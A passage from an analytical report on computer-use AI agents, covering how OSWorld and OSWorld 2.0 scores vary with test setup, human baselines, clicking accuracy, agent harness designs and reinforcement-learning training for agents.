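XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 to avoid many of these faults. It hosts the websites itself, so they don't change unexpectedly. Coding agents wrote tests for the scoring scripts, and two people independently completed every workflow. The team looked for good solutions that a script would reject and shortcuts that would earn undeserved credit. For example, a script that checks only the stops on a walking route could accept a driving route.

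Even so, the test changed between the 24 June 2026 release, which the paper used, and the 8 August release. Developers add to the differences with their own choices, such as the offline subset that OpenAI and Google use and Anthropic's modified tasks.

Three models have enough results to show how much such choices matter. The table draws on the notes that Steel.dev attaches to each entry.

| Model | Conditions | Who ran the test | Partial score |
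|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release, one action per turn | Benchmark team | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release, batched tool calls | Benchmark team | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Comparison table published with Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Launch result | OpenAI | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500-step budget | Snorkel AI | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August release, offline subset | OpenAI | 65.7% |
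| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum reasoning, batched tool calls | Snorkel AI | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August release, offline subset | Benchmark team | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Average of five runs | Anthropic | 70.6% |

The gap between 54.8% and 55.7% for Opus 4.8 is about one task out of 108, so the two results are practically the same. Batched tool calls changed the score by 5.5 points, even though the same team ran the same model on the same release. Forecasters should therefore worry more about a test's setup than about who ran it.

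GPT-5.6 Sol scored three points higher on the offline subset than on the full test, but Opus 5's offline result falls between its other two results. The subset may be slightly easier for some models, or the difference may come from the August changes. Developers also differ in which score they report. OpenAI gives the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, Google gave the best of three runs, and Anthropic gave the average of five runs for Opus 5. Reporting the best run raises a score a little even when the agent is no better.

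Fable 5.1's 77.9% is harder to interpret because it has no matching run under the official settings. The published account of a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0* by Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab adds to the uncertainty, putting the model's binary completion above 45%, while Steel.dev lists 41.7%. According to the same account, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on certain tasks because Anthropic's safeguards intervened. Those zeros lowered the models' scores for a reason unrelated to their ability to operate a computer.

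The choice of AI judge is a smaller concern. The benchmark team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the checks that need judgement, and Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to judge Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Since these checks make up only 11.53% of the total score, reversing one judgement in ten would typically move the result by about one point at most.

The scoring rule affects reported scores far more. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, so Epoch AI shows 20.6% and Steel.dev shows 54.8% for the same run of Opus 4.8.

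Yuan explained that the team weights each check in the partial score by its importance and difficulty, so entering a name correctly earns less than handling the fact on which the whole task depends. Because the scripts check only the final state, an agent can get an early step wrong and still earn credit for later ones, so a partial score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the work remains.

### Where the human baseline comes from

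The 72.36% human baseline comes from a single exercise in the original study. *OSWorld* recruited computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They attempted every task, and the researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. The published rates correspond to 267 successes on 369 tasks, which suggests one scored attempt per task.

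The median OSWorld task took people 111.94 seconds, but a significant number took 15 minutes or more. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of 100 sampled tasks from WebArena, a test of web browsing, in a median of about 35 seconds. The researchers concluded that OSWorld's tasks are harder, but faulty tasks could also have caused part of the difference.

*OSWorld* does not analyse why the students failed the other 102 tasks. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation, real difficulty and invalid tasks, some of which the OSWorld team has since repaired. The students' success rate varied little by category. It was 75.0% on operating-system tasks, 71.8% on office software, 70.5% on everyday programs such as the browser, 73.5% on GIMP and VS Code, and 73.3% on tasks that involved several programs. If unfamiliar software had caused most of the failures, the rate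 would probably have been lower for an image editor than for a browser. The even spread is weak evidence for causes that affect all categories, such as careless mistakes, vague wording and strict scoring scripts.

Scoring errors alone could have lowered the students' score by several points. If 17.5% to 21% of their failures were scored wrongly, as in the two studies of agents, their corrected score would be about 77% or 78%. The correction could be larger, because the students worked with the original scripts, before XLANG Lab fixed 300 problems. It could also be smaller if people fail for different reasons than agents do.

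Nobody appears to have published a human success rate for the repaired tasks. XLANG Lab still used the original figure of about 72% when it announced OSWorld-Verified, and developers have continued to compare their agents with that figure. The closest later evidence is from *Work2Skill*, which recorded people completing 286 of the repaired tasks in an average of 80 seconds. It left out impossible tasks and discarded unsuccessful recordings, so the data can't show how often people fail.

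The recordings set a lower limit on what people can do collectively. They cover 286 tasks, nearly four-fifths of the test. If people also recognised the impossible tasks, which make up about 8%, the total would reach roughly 87%. That is slightly above Fable 5's score, but it counts only the group's successes, whereas the students' 72.36% is the success rate of individual attempts.

Other tests show that a human baseline depends heavily on the people and tasks used to measure it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people's success rates on their first attempts at ordinary browser tasks ranged from 60.0% to 88.6%. On later attempts the range narrowed to 74.3–85.7%, mainly because the weakest performer improved by 14 percentage points. The four did not all attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some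 of the spread.

Task selection has a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of short puzzles outside computer use, had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions, and their average success rate was 80.3%. It then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. On the 136 questions in the final test, the same people's success rate was 90.8%. Selection alone thus raised the human baseline by more than ten points. People still got about 9% of attempts wrong on these selected questions, which took a median of one minute.

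The human baseline can reach 100% on easy tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests single interface elements such as menus and sliders, and its tasks take a median of two actions. All three people who tried a set of 278 tasks completed every one, and none reported a faulty task. The students' failures on OSWorld therefore probably had little to do with basic clicking and typing.

### What a score above the baseline shows

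The 72.36% human baseline comes from students who attempted the OSWorld tasks before they were repaired, whereas agents tested on OSWorld-Verified attempt the repaired versions. Some agents also had advantages that the students lacked, such as the ten attempts per task that raised Agent S3's score above the baseline.

The students were also new to the software. Someone who uses spreadsheets every day would probably complete more of the spreadsheet tasks than a student who had never opened LibreOffice Calc, but nobody has measured experienced users on the full test. Agents already know about these programs from manuals, forums and other training data. This knowledge is an advantage in actual use, but it means the baseline compares agents with people who lack it.

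Fable 5's lead of 13.6 points is much larger than the sampling error of the students' score, which is about 2.3 points if the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool. Fable 5 would also still lead if the students' score were corrected to 78%. By August 2026, then, the best agents were very probably more reliable at two-minute desktop tasks than a capable person using the program for the first time.

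That level of skill is useful for routine requests such as changing a setting, reformatting a document or exporting a file. It doesn't show that agents do better than experienced staff, and it gives little evidence of how they would handle longer jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, the best agents still complete around 32% of workflows under near-standard conditions.

### Human success on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab has published human times for the newer test but no human success rate. The median of 1.6 hours is an estimate of how long a skilled user would need, based on timings by the two people who checked each workflow. *OSWORLD 2.0* doesn't report how many workflows a new group of people would complete correctly on their first attempt.

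The checking process shows that the workflows are possible. Both checkers completed each one. When they disagreed about the result or the scoring, the team revised the task, and it removed tasks that remained unclear or impossible. But a success rate from this process would be close to 100% by design, much as the puzzle test's baseline rose after the researchers removed the questions people found hard.

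An ordinary office worker would almost certainly score below 100%, because even careful people overlook an email or enter a wrong date in an hour and a half of work. If we assume 27 independent checks per workflow, as we did earlier for agents, a person who passed each check 99% of the time would complete about 76% of workflows. At 98% per check, the figure falls to 58%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same workflows, which would raise both figures.

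The gap between agents and people on long computer work is therefore unknown. An agent that completes 32% of workflows is 68 points short of a perfect score, but it might be only 30 or 40 points short of a competent person working without a second check. To measure it, researchers would need people who had not helped build the test to attempt each workflow once, scored by the same scripts. At about 1.6 hours per workflow, one attempt at all 108 would take about 170 hours.

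## Gains from better clicking and better agent software

Repairs to OSWorld explain only a small part of the rise in scores since July 2025, so most of it came from the agents themselves. Two improvements look like one-time gains. Models learned to click in the right place, and developers built harnesses that let models take more steps, run code and remember more of their work. Experiments that change the harness but keep the same model provide the best evidence of how much more either improvement can add.

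### How clicking became accurate

*OS-Wizard* (2026) trains agents for specialised software. The model clicks by calling a function named computer_use with an action and horizontal and vertical coordinates, which it has to estimate from an image.

Small buttons on large screens made accurate clicking hard. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,581 instructions, each paired with a full screenshot from an operating system or a program such as Photoshop, AutoCAD or MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of the software took the screenshots, during their normal work where possible, and drew a box around each target. A model passes if its click lands inside the box. The average target filled 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an earlier test that used cropped images.

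According to *FocusUI* (2026), the average screenshot in ScreenSpot-Pro measures 3,267 by 1,727 pixels, so a typical target is about as large as a square 63 pixels wide. Models of the time couldn't process images that large. One accepted up to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, and another worked at 448 by 448. Shrinking the screenshot to 448 by 448 leaves a target equivalent to a square 12 pixels wide. The best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets.

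Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 18.9% to 48.1%, without further training, by zooming in on parts of the screenshot. GPT-4o first suggests where to look, for example in the panel that usually holds a delete button. The program crops the screenshot to that area and repeats the search until the crop is small enough for OS-Atlas-7B to locate the target. GPT-4o then checks the answer.

Training later made the separate search unnecessary. Developers trained models on millions of interface elements labelled with their positions, then improved them with reinforcement learning. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* reached 52.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to narrow its focus in stages. Its training used 18,500 examples, compared with around 10 million for some competing models. General models also began to accept larger images. OpenAI lists scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol,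 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools.

The share of missed targets fell from 81% to 7% in less than two years. GPT-6 Astra misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the test. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) reports that a review of the original ScreenSpot changed 11.3% of the samples to fix misplaced boxes and ambiguous instructions. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of spatial instructions, a majority of five reviewers judged 11 of 196 sampled items ambiguous. ScreenSpot-Pro may have fewer such errors, because at least two people checked every item.

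Most of the remaining misses are probably real mistakes in choosing what to click, rather than in aiming. *ConClick* (2026) analysed the errors of ten models on five datasets and found that most wrong clicks landed on another element of the interface. Different models also repeatedly chose the same wrong elements. By its estimate, at most 6% of these clicks would have done what the user wanted. A model that confuses two similar icons needs to understand the software better, and seeing the screen more clearly will help it little.

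### Click errors during whole tasks

Accuracy on single screenshots doesn't show how often clicks fail in the middle of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) studied this with 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. The tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. For each step in recorded runs, annotators marked which subgoal it pursued, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged new runs in the same way. Its verdicts on whether a subgoal was complete matched the annotators' 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person's did (95.6%).

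The table shows the share of each model's actions that made progress towards a possible subgoal.

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

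These figures don't measure aim directly, because a click can hit the intended button and still make no progress if that button was the wrong choice. Keyboard actions offer a rough comparison because typing requires no aim. Opus 4.8's clicks make progress as often as its keyboard actions do, and GPT-5.6 Sol's clicks do so more often, which suggests that poor aim causes few of these models' failures. This fits the recordings, in which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely click on the wrong coordinates. MiniMax M3 often misses even basic targets, such as the button that closes a window.

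Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse at judging progress than at judging completion. But MiniMax M3's clicks succeed only half as often as its keyboard actions, so its developer could still gain a lot from better clicking. Qwen's developers have already raised their 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on clicks from 65.9% in version 3.6 to 82.7% in version 3.8. Gains like these help weaker models catch up but don't raise the best score.

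The leading models have more room to improve at dragging, where about a quarter of Opus 4.8's attempts make no progress. Agents also struggle with unfamiliar specialist software. *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of materials-science work, reports at least one misplaced click in about 30% of the inspected runs in which ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 used the screen. The agent recovered in half of these runs. In one of the others, it kept clicking the wrong icons in a crowded toolbar, opened one data grid after another and ran out of steps. Doubao-seed-1-8 is older than the models in the table, so current agents probably lose fewer runs to misplaced clicks.

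Even perfect clicking would leave most failures in place. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) sorted 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.4 used the graphical interface. The main problem was carrying out the workflow in 61.3% of them, and finding the right control or navigating the interface in the other 38.7%.

### Step budgets and batched actions

The simplest change to a harness is to allow the agent more steps, but the gains shrink quickly. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 results that Yutori lists, raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 added 0.61 to the log-odds of success on OSWorld-Verified, and raising it from 50 to 100 added 0.20.

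*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 completed about 13% to 14% of the benchmark's workflows whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. With the 500-step limit, it used an average of 95 steps, so it usually stopped well before reaching the limit. Raising the limit helps only if an agent would otherwise run out of steps with useful work left to do.

Batched tool calls let an agent take several actions per turn. They raised binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 18.5% to 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7. The benchmark has 108 workflows, so Opus 4.8 completed about two more and Opus 4.7 about five more. Opus 4.7's partial score stayed at about 49%.

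With batching, which lets an agent take several actions between looks at the screen, Opus 4.8 averaged 103 turns and 482 actions per workflow, compared with 191 of each without it, at a slightly lower cost. An agent can batch only actions whose results it can predict. It can fill in six fields of a form at once, but if a click opens an unfamiliar page, it has to look before it continues. GPT-5.5 already batches its actions in every run, so it can't improve further by adopting batching.

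### Code alongside the screen

An agent that can run code can often skip the clicking, but code alone is not enough. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested coding agents installed on OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines, giving them the task instructions but no special tools for operating the screen. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, compared with 78.7% for the same model working through the screen. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%, compared with 78.0%. An audit of the results raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%, closing most of the gap.

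Agents do better when they can choose between code, the screen and accessibility data, which is the structured description of buttons and fields that programs provide for assistive technologies such as screen readers. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an interface at Microsoft Research that offers all three. With accessibility data, an agent can refer to a checkbox by its identity instead of estimating its position. The agent can also send a batch of actions with a condition in the middle, such as ticking the box, waiting until it is ticked and then pressing "Save". Before each action the interface checks that the target still exists, and afterwards it reports what changed.

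With this interface, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, 3.8 points more than its result on the official leaderboard, at 20% lower cost. GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.4%, 3.6 points higher than with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also supports all three channels. The GPT-6 Astra comparison is stricter because the researchers ran both sides under matched conditions. Since both interfaces support the same channels, it shows that the design of the channels also matters.

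Some of the improvement came from simple fixes. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft studied agents' recurring mistakes and wrote a page of instructions on how to use the interface, which cut the share of malformed commands from 17.4% to 1.4%. With so few malformed commands left, eliminating the rest would add almost no further gain.

### StateAct and the separate clicker

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, went further and made code the default. They argue that a screenshot can leave out important information. For example, a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number, but reading the file shows which it is.

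The main agent in this harness, built at Salesforce, can't control the mouse. It first looks for where a program stores its data, such as the calendar's file or the mail database, and reads or edits the data there. If it can't find a way to do that, or if the job is visual, it hands that part to a GUI subagent, a separate run of a model that works through the screen and returns a short report. Another subagent handles websites, mostly by reading the structure of the page. The harness keeps the plan in view with a checklist outside the conversation.

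When the main agent marks the task as finished, a checker that was given only the instructions inspects the saved result. It can send the work back up to three times. In one run, the checker found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder.

With Claude Opus 4.8 in every role, StateAct raised binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to 26.9% and the partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The cost per workflow fell from about $72 to $7.80. Yang and colleagues removed StateAct's components one at a time to see which mattered.

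| Version of StateAct | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without the plan and the summaries of earlier work | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself, no GUI subagent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Command line only, no subagents or checker | 15.7% | 45.9% |

The first three removals lowered binary completion by 3.8, 5.6 and 8.4 points. These losses add up to 17.8 points, nearly three times the 6.3 points that the whole harness gained over the standard one, so the parts clearly depend on one another.

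A post on the Hugging Face page for *StateAct* describes a much larger gain, with SFR-CUA, Salesforce's 31-billion-parameter computer-use model, rising from 7.6 to 43.2 on OSWorld 2.0. Both numbers are partial scores. SFR-CUA scored 7.6% when it did everything itself. In the run that scored 43.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 was the main agent and SFR-CUA only operated the screen. That pairing completed 18.5% of the workflows, fewer than Opus 4.8 completed with the standard harness. Most of the jump therefore comes from adding a far stronger model, and the gain with the model held fixed is 6.3 points.

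The SFR-CUA runs are still a useful test of splitting an agent into a planner and a clicker. Developers of earlier harnesses often paired a general model with a specialist because the general model clicked badly. Using SFR-CUA instead of Opus 4.8 as the clicker lowered StateAct's partial score by only 0.8 points on OSWorld-Verified (from 81.9% to 81.1%), but by 18.4 points on OSWorld 2.0.

That second loss is suspiciously large. When Opus 4.8 filled every role, the main agent called on the GUI subagent in only 28 of the 108 workflows. If the change had affected only those 28, they would have lost an average of 71 points each. Perhaps the main agent called on the weaker clicker more often, or scores vary a lot from run to run. The specialist did not beat a general model that could already click well in either test, so pairing the two no longer helps a leading agent click more accurately. Delegation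 can still help by keeping hundreds of screenshots out of the main agent's working memory.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 gap

A model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window, and a long task soon fills it. Agents usually summarise the earlier work and continue, but each summary can lose details, such as why a fix failed. OpenAI has added a feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

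The most dramatic evidence that memory helps comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, so it isn't a plain success rate.

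OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

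This gap is weak evidence that better harnesses will keep raising scores. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex already preserve it, so the switch removed a handicap that these products don't have. The result is stronger evidence that a generic test harness can hide much of what a model can do.

The results also count against the idea that stronger models always need less from their harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard harness. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, so the models improved enormously without better memory. But switching to the harness with better memory still added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two comparisons use different sets of games, so the exact difference means little, but there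 is no sign that the newer model needed better memory any less.

### Whether harness gains are running out

Models do absorb some of the work that harnesses once did. In 2025 a separate program had to zoom in on ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots, but GPT-6 Astra now locates nearly all the targets unaided. The ability to use code may also move from the harness into the model. Earlier developers attached a command line to a model that could only click, whereas *OS-Helix* (2026) describes a model trained from the start to mix clicks with Python and shell commands.

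Comparisons of whole harnesses often find small differences too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, the scores of five harnesses with the same model spanned 4.9 points, while those of twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8. This overstates the contrast a little, because twelve scores will usually span a wider range than five. The paper also cites a study in which 35 successive releases of one coding harness, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. But *OS-Bench* (2026), which has agents adapt software to run on another operating system, found that Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 11.0% of the Linux tasks in one harness and 23.1% in another, and that no harness was best for every model.

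The strongest evidence that harness gains continue comes from OSWorld-Verified. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Huawei's openJiuwen Team (2026) reached 93.5% with Claude Opus 5, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model. The new harness removed about three-fifths of the failures without any training.

Before the agent acts, the harness runs a read-only pass that inspects the files and programs the task mentions. This pass may mark the task as impossible, but only if it finds evidence. During the work, the harness shows the model only the three latest screenshots, repeats the key facts before every decision, and keeps count of things the screen doesn't show, such as unsaved changes and repeated failures. After each desktop action, the harness reports success or failure, usually with a new image of the window. The agent can also check a saved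 file by reading it from disk.

Some of this gain may not carry over to other work. A check for impossible tasks helps more on OSWorld, which deliberately includes some, than in an ordinary office. The harness counts only actions such as clicks and typing against the agent's budget, not shell commands, file edits or extra looks at the screen. The openJiuwen Team wrote most of the harness's working rules in response to failures it had observed. If those failures occurred on OSWorld tasks, the rules may fit that test unusually well. StateAct, which was built for long workflows, raised Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified only from 77.3% to 78.4%.

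Log-odds make the gains easier to compare, though only roughly across the two tests, whose slopes may differ.

| Change to the harness | Model | Test | Success rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step budget from 50 to 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 58.1% to 62.9% | 0.20 |
| Batched tool calls | Claude Opus 4.7 | OSWorld 2.0 | 13.9% to 18.2% | 0.32 |
| Batched tool calls | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 18.5% to 20.6% | 0.13 |
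| Hybrid Computer Use | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4% to 35.2% | 0.17 |
| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% to 26.9% | 0.35 |
| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 77.3% to 78.4% | 0.06 |
| openJiuwen | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% to 93.5% | 1.05 |

Leading agents have little left to gain from more accurate clicking, separate clicking models, larger step budgets or simple batching of actions. Many leaderboard runs still use only the screen, though, and adding a way to run code can give those agents a one-time gain of several points.

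Checking and memory on long workflows have more room to improve, and StateAct's failures give some idea of how much. Its checker passed 68 of the 76 workflows that contained an error. Yang and colleagues' audit identified only 14 failures that a better check of this kind should have caught, such as a file saved in the wrong place. Repairing all 14 would have raised the agent's binary completion from 26.9% to about 40%. But only 6 of the 28 workflows that the checker sent back ended in full success. At that rate, catching the 14 would have added three completions and raised the score to about 30%.

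The largest group of failures, 38 of 79, came from wrong values and misread instructions. The checker rarely caught these because it read the same sources and made the same mistake. A stronger model is more likely to fix such errors. In Snorkel AI's run without StateAct, Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the workflows. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was 0.57 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 from StateAct.

New harness designs will probably keep raising scores on OSWorld 2.0, since StateAct and Hybrid Computer Use both appeared within about four months of the test's release. Another gain the size of StateAct's would take an agent from 35% to about 43%. Adding several such gains to a forecast would be risky, because the designs overlap. Both, for example, let the agent skip reading the screen when a program can supply the same information directly.

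## Reinforcement learning compute and training environments

Wrong values and misread instructions were the largest group of errors that StateAct's checker missed, and a better harness rarely catches them. Developers try to train the model not to make such errors, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks. Developers can always pay for more RL, but published training runs suggest that it will keep driving progress only if they keep supplying new tasks along with the computing power.

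### How an agent learns from its attempts

*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Qwen-CUA is an Alibaba agent that sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. It first learns by imitating recordings of people and other models, so it can already finish some tasks when RL begins.

Each RL task consists of an instruction, a saved state of a virtual machine and a script that scores the final state from 0 to 1. The training system starts up to 20 copies of the machine, and the model attempts the task in each, choosing its actions with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The system drops attempts that broke down for technical reasons, keeps 16, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

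advantage of an attempt = (r − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score, σ is the group's standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. It also limits changes that would move the model far from the version that made the attempts.

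The script checks only the end result, so a pointless click in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the decisive one. Training still works because useful actions are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it takes many attempts to detect the difference. Qwen-CUA's final run made 1,000 updates, each using 128 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of about two million attempts.

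### Why practice is expensive

That run used 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about five days, or 61,440 GPU-hours. Half of the chips ran the model during its attempts and half updated it. The training system also kept up to 2,000 virtual machines active. At the reported utilisation, each attempt used a machine for roughly four or five minutes.

Much of that time is spent waiting for software. A model practising mathematics only has to write an answer, but a computer-use agent has to wait for menus to open and pages to load. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot at 2 to 3 seconds. An attempt with 100 actions therefore includes three to five minutes of waiting, not counting the model's own computing time.

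Each attempt also normally needs its own running copy of the software, because one attempt may delete a file that another needs. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets attempts share the running programs and separates only the parts that can change, such as files, databases and browser sessions. With eight environments running at once, attempts finished up to 6.2 times as fast, and each environment used as little as a ninth of the memory. A small model with 4 billion parameters gained 3.9 points on OSWorld from RL whether it trained this way or in conventional containers. A developer can make this saving only once, but all later practice then needs fewer computing resources.

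Long attempts also pose a problem because they produce more screenshots than a model can process at once. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, split each attempt into overlapping segments, each with a few recent screenshots and a text record of what came before. This made training 2.83 times as fast as treating every step as a separate example.

A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so two million attempts would yield at most about a quarter of a megabyte. Developers can get more information from each attempt by awarding partial credit, as Qwen-CUA's scripts do for some tasks. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes a method in which another model grades each proposed step, so the agent can learn from the good steps in a failed attempt, but it also picks up the grader's mistakes.

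### Why the model must sometimes succeed

If all 16 attempts at a task fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. If the model passes a task with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 includes both a success and a failure is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 81% for a task the model passes one time in ten, 15% for one time in a hundred and under 2% for one time in a thousand. A model that almost never completes an hour-long workflow would therefore learn nothing from nearly all its practice on it, unless the script gives partial credit.

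Developers choose RL tasks that the model passes only some of the time. Before RL, the Qwen team had the model try each candidate task eight times and kept those it passed at least once but not every time. Lv and colleagues generated more than 24,000 tasks and kept nearly 3,000 for RL. During training, they gave the most weight to tasks the model passed about half the time, and about a quarter as much to tasks it passed one time in ten.

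They also adapted tasks to the model. When the model failed a task, their system found the first step that went wrong and built easier tasks around the intermediate goals. When the model succeeded, the system combined similar tasks into a harder one. Adding these tailored tasks raised the OSWorld score of a 9-billion-parameter model from 64.6% to 68.7%.

As the model improves, it begins to succeed occasionally at tasks that were once too hard, and tasks that used to be informative become too easy. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks. A stronger base model gives RL more successful attempts to learn from at the start.

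### How much RL has added

Early results came from modest amounts of live practice. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports 56.7% on OSWorld for an agent that learned mainly from stored attempts at synthetic tasks. Its developers concluded that learning from stored attempts was reaching its limits and that further improvement would come from live practice, where early rewards were still rising. ByteDance had already used live practice to train the agent described in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) then trained two Qwen models on 10,858 generated tasks.

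The table compares these and other runs. The log-odds gains are only roughly comparable because the models started from different levels and some were tested on the original OSWorld.

| Model | What the training added | Test | Success rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | RL, mostly on browser tasks | OSWorld | 43.0% to 47.5% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RL in CUA-Sandbox | OSWorld | 22.2% to 26.0% | 0.21 |
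| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Demonstrations and RL from CUA-Gym | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% to 62.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Demonstrations and RL from CUA-Gym | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% to 72.6% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The full SCALECUA training | OSWorld | 43.9% to 68.7% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-CUA, compared with Qwen3.7 | New demonstrations, tasks, RL and a longer screenshot history | OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% to 86.2% | 0.82 |

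In the CUA-Gym runs, RL probably accounts for the whole gain. The smaller model scored about 53% after learning from demonstrations, slightly below its original 54.5%, and RL then raised it to 62.1%. Qwen-CUA's improvement is harder to attribute because so much changed at once. In its final RL run, the score on a separate set of tasks rose only from 0.734 to 0.770.

SCALECUA's large gain is partly due to the model's familiarity with the test software. Lv and colleagues generated training tasks for all ten of OSWorld's application categories, so the model practised on the programs it was later tested on. Gains on unfamiliar software are smaller. The two CUA-Gym models improved by 3.7 and 2.0 points (0.15 and 0.08 in log-odds) on WebArena, whose websites were not part of their training. UI-TARS-2's gain of 0.18 on OSWorld also came mostly from browser practice that transferred to desktop tasks.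 These smaller figures are a better guide to how much one round of RL helps with software the agent has never used.

Most of these models were also catching up with better ones. Training for the CUA-Gym models began with successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a leading developer has no stronger model to copy. Qwen-CUA is the exception on short tasks, where it scored 86.2%, about the same as Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. On OSWorld 2.0 it completed 18.5% of the workflows, up from 2.5% for Qwen3.7 but well below Claude Opus 5's 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run.

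RL can also teach agents to batch actions, or take several in one turn, which some developers have instead added through the harness. The smaller CUA-Gym model went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9 during training, and its attempts became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of performance. It learned to group predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, because attempts that finished within the step limit scored better.

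### Scaling curves and their ceilings

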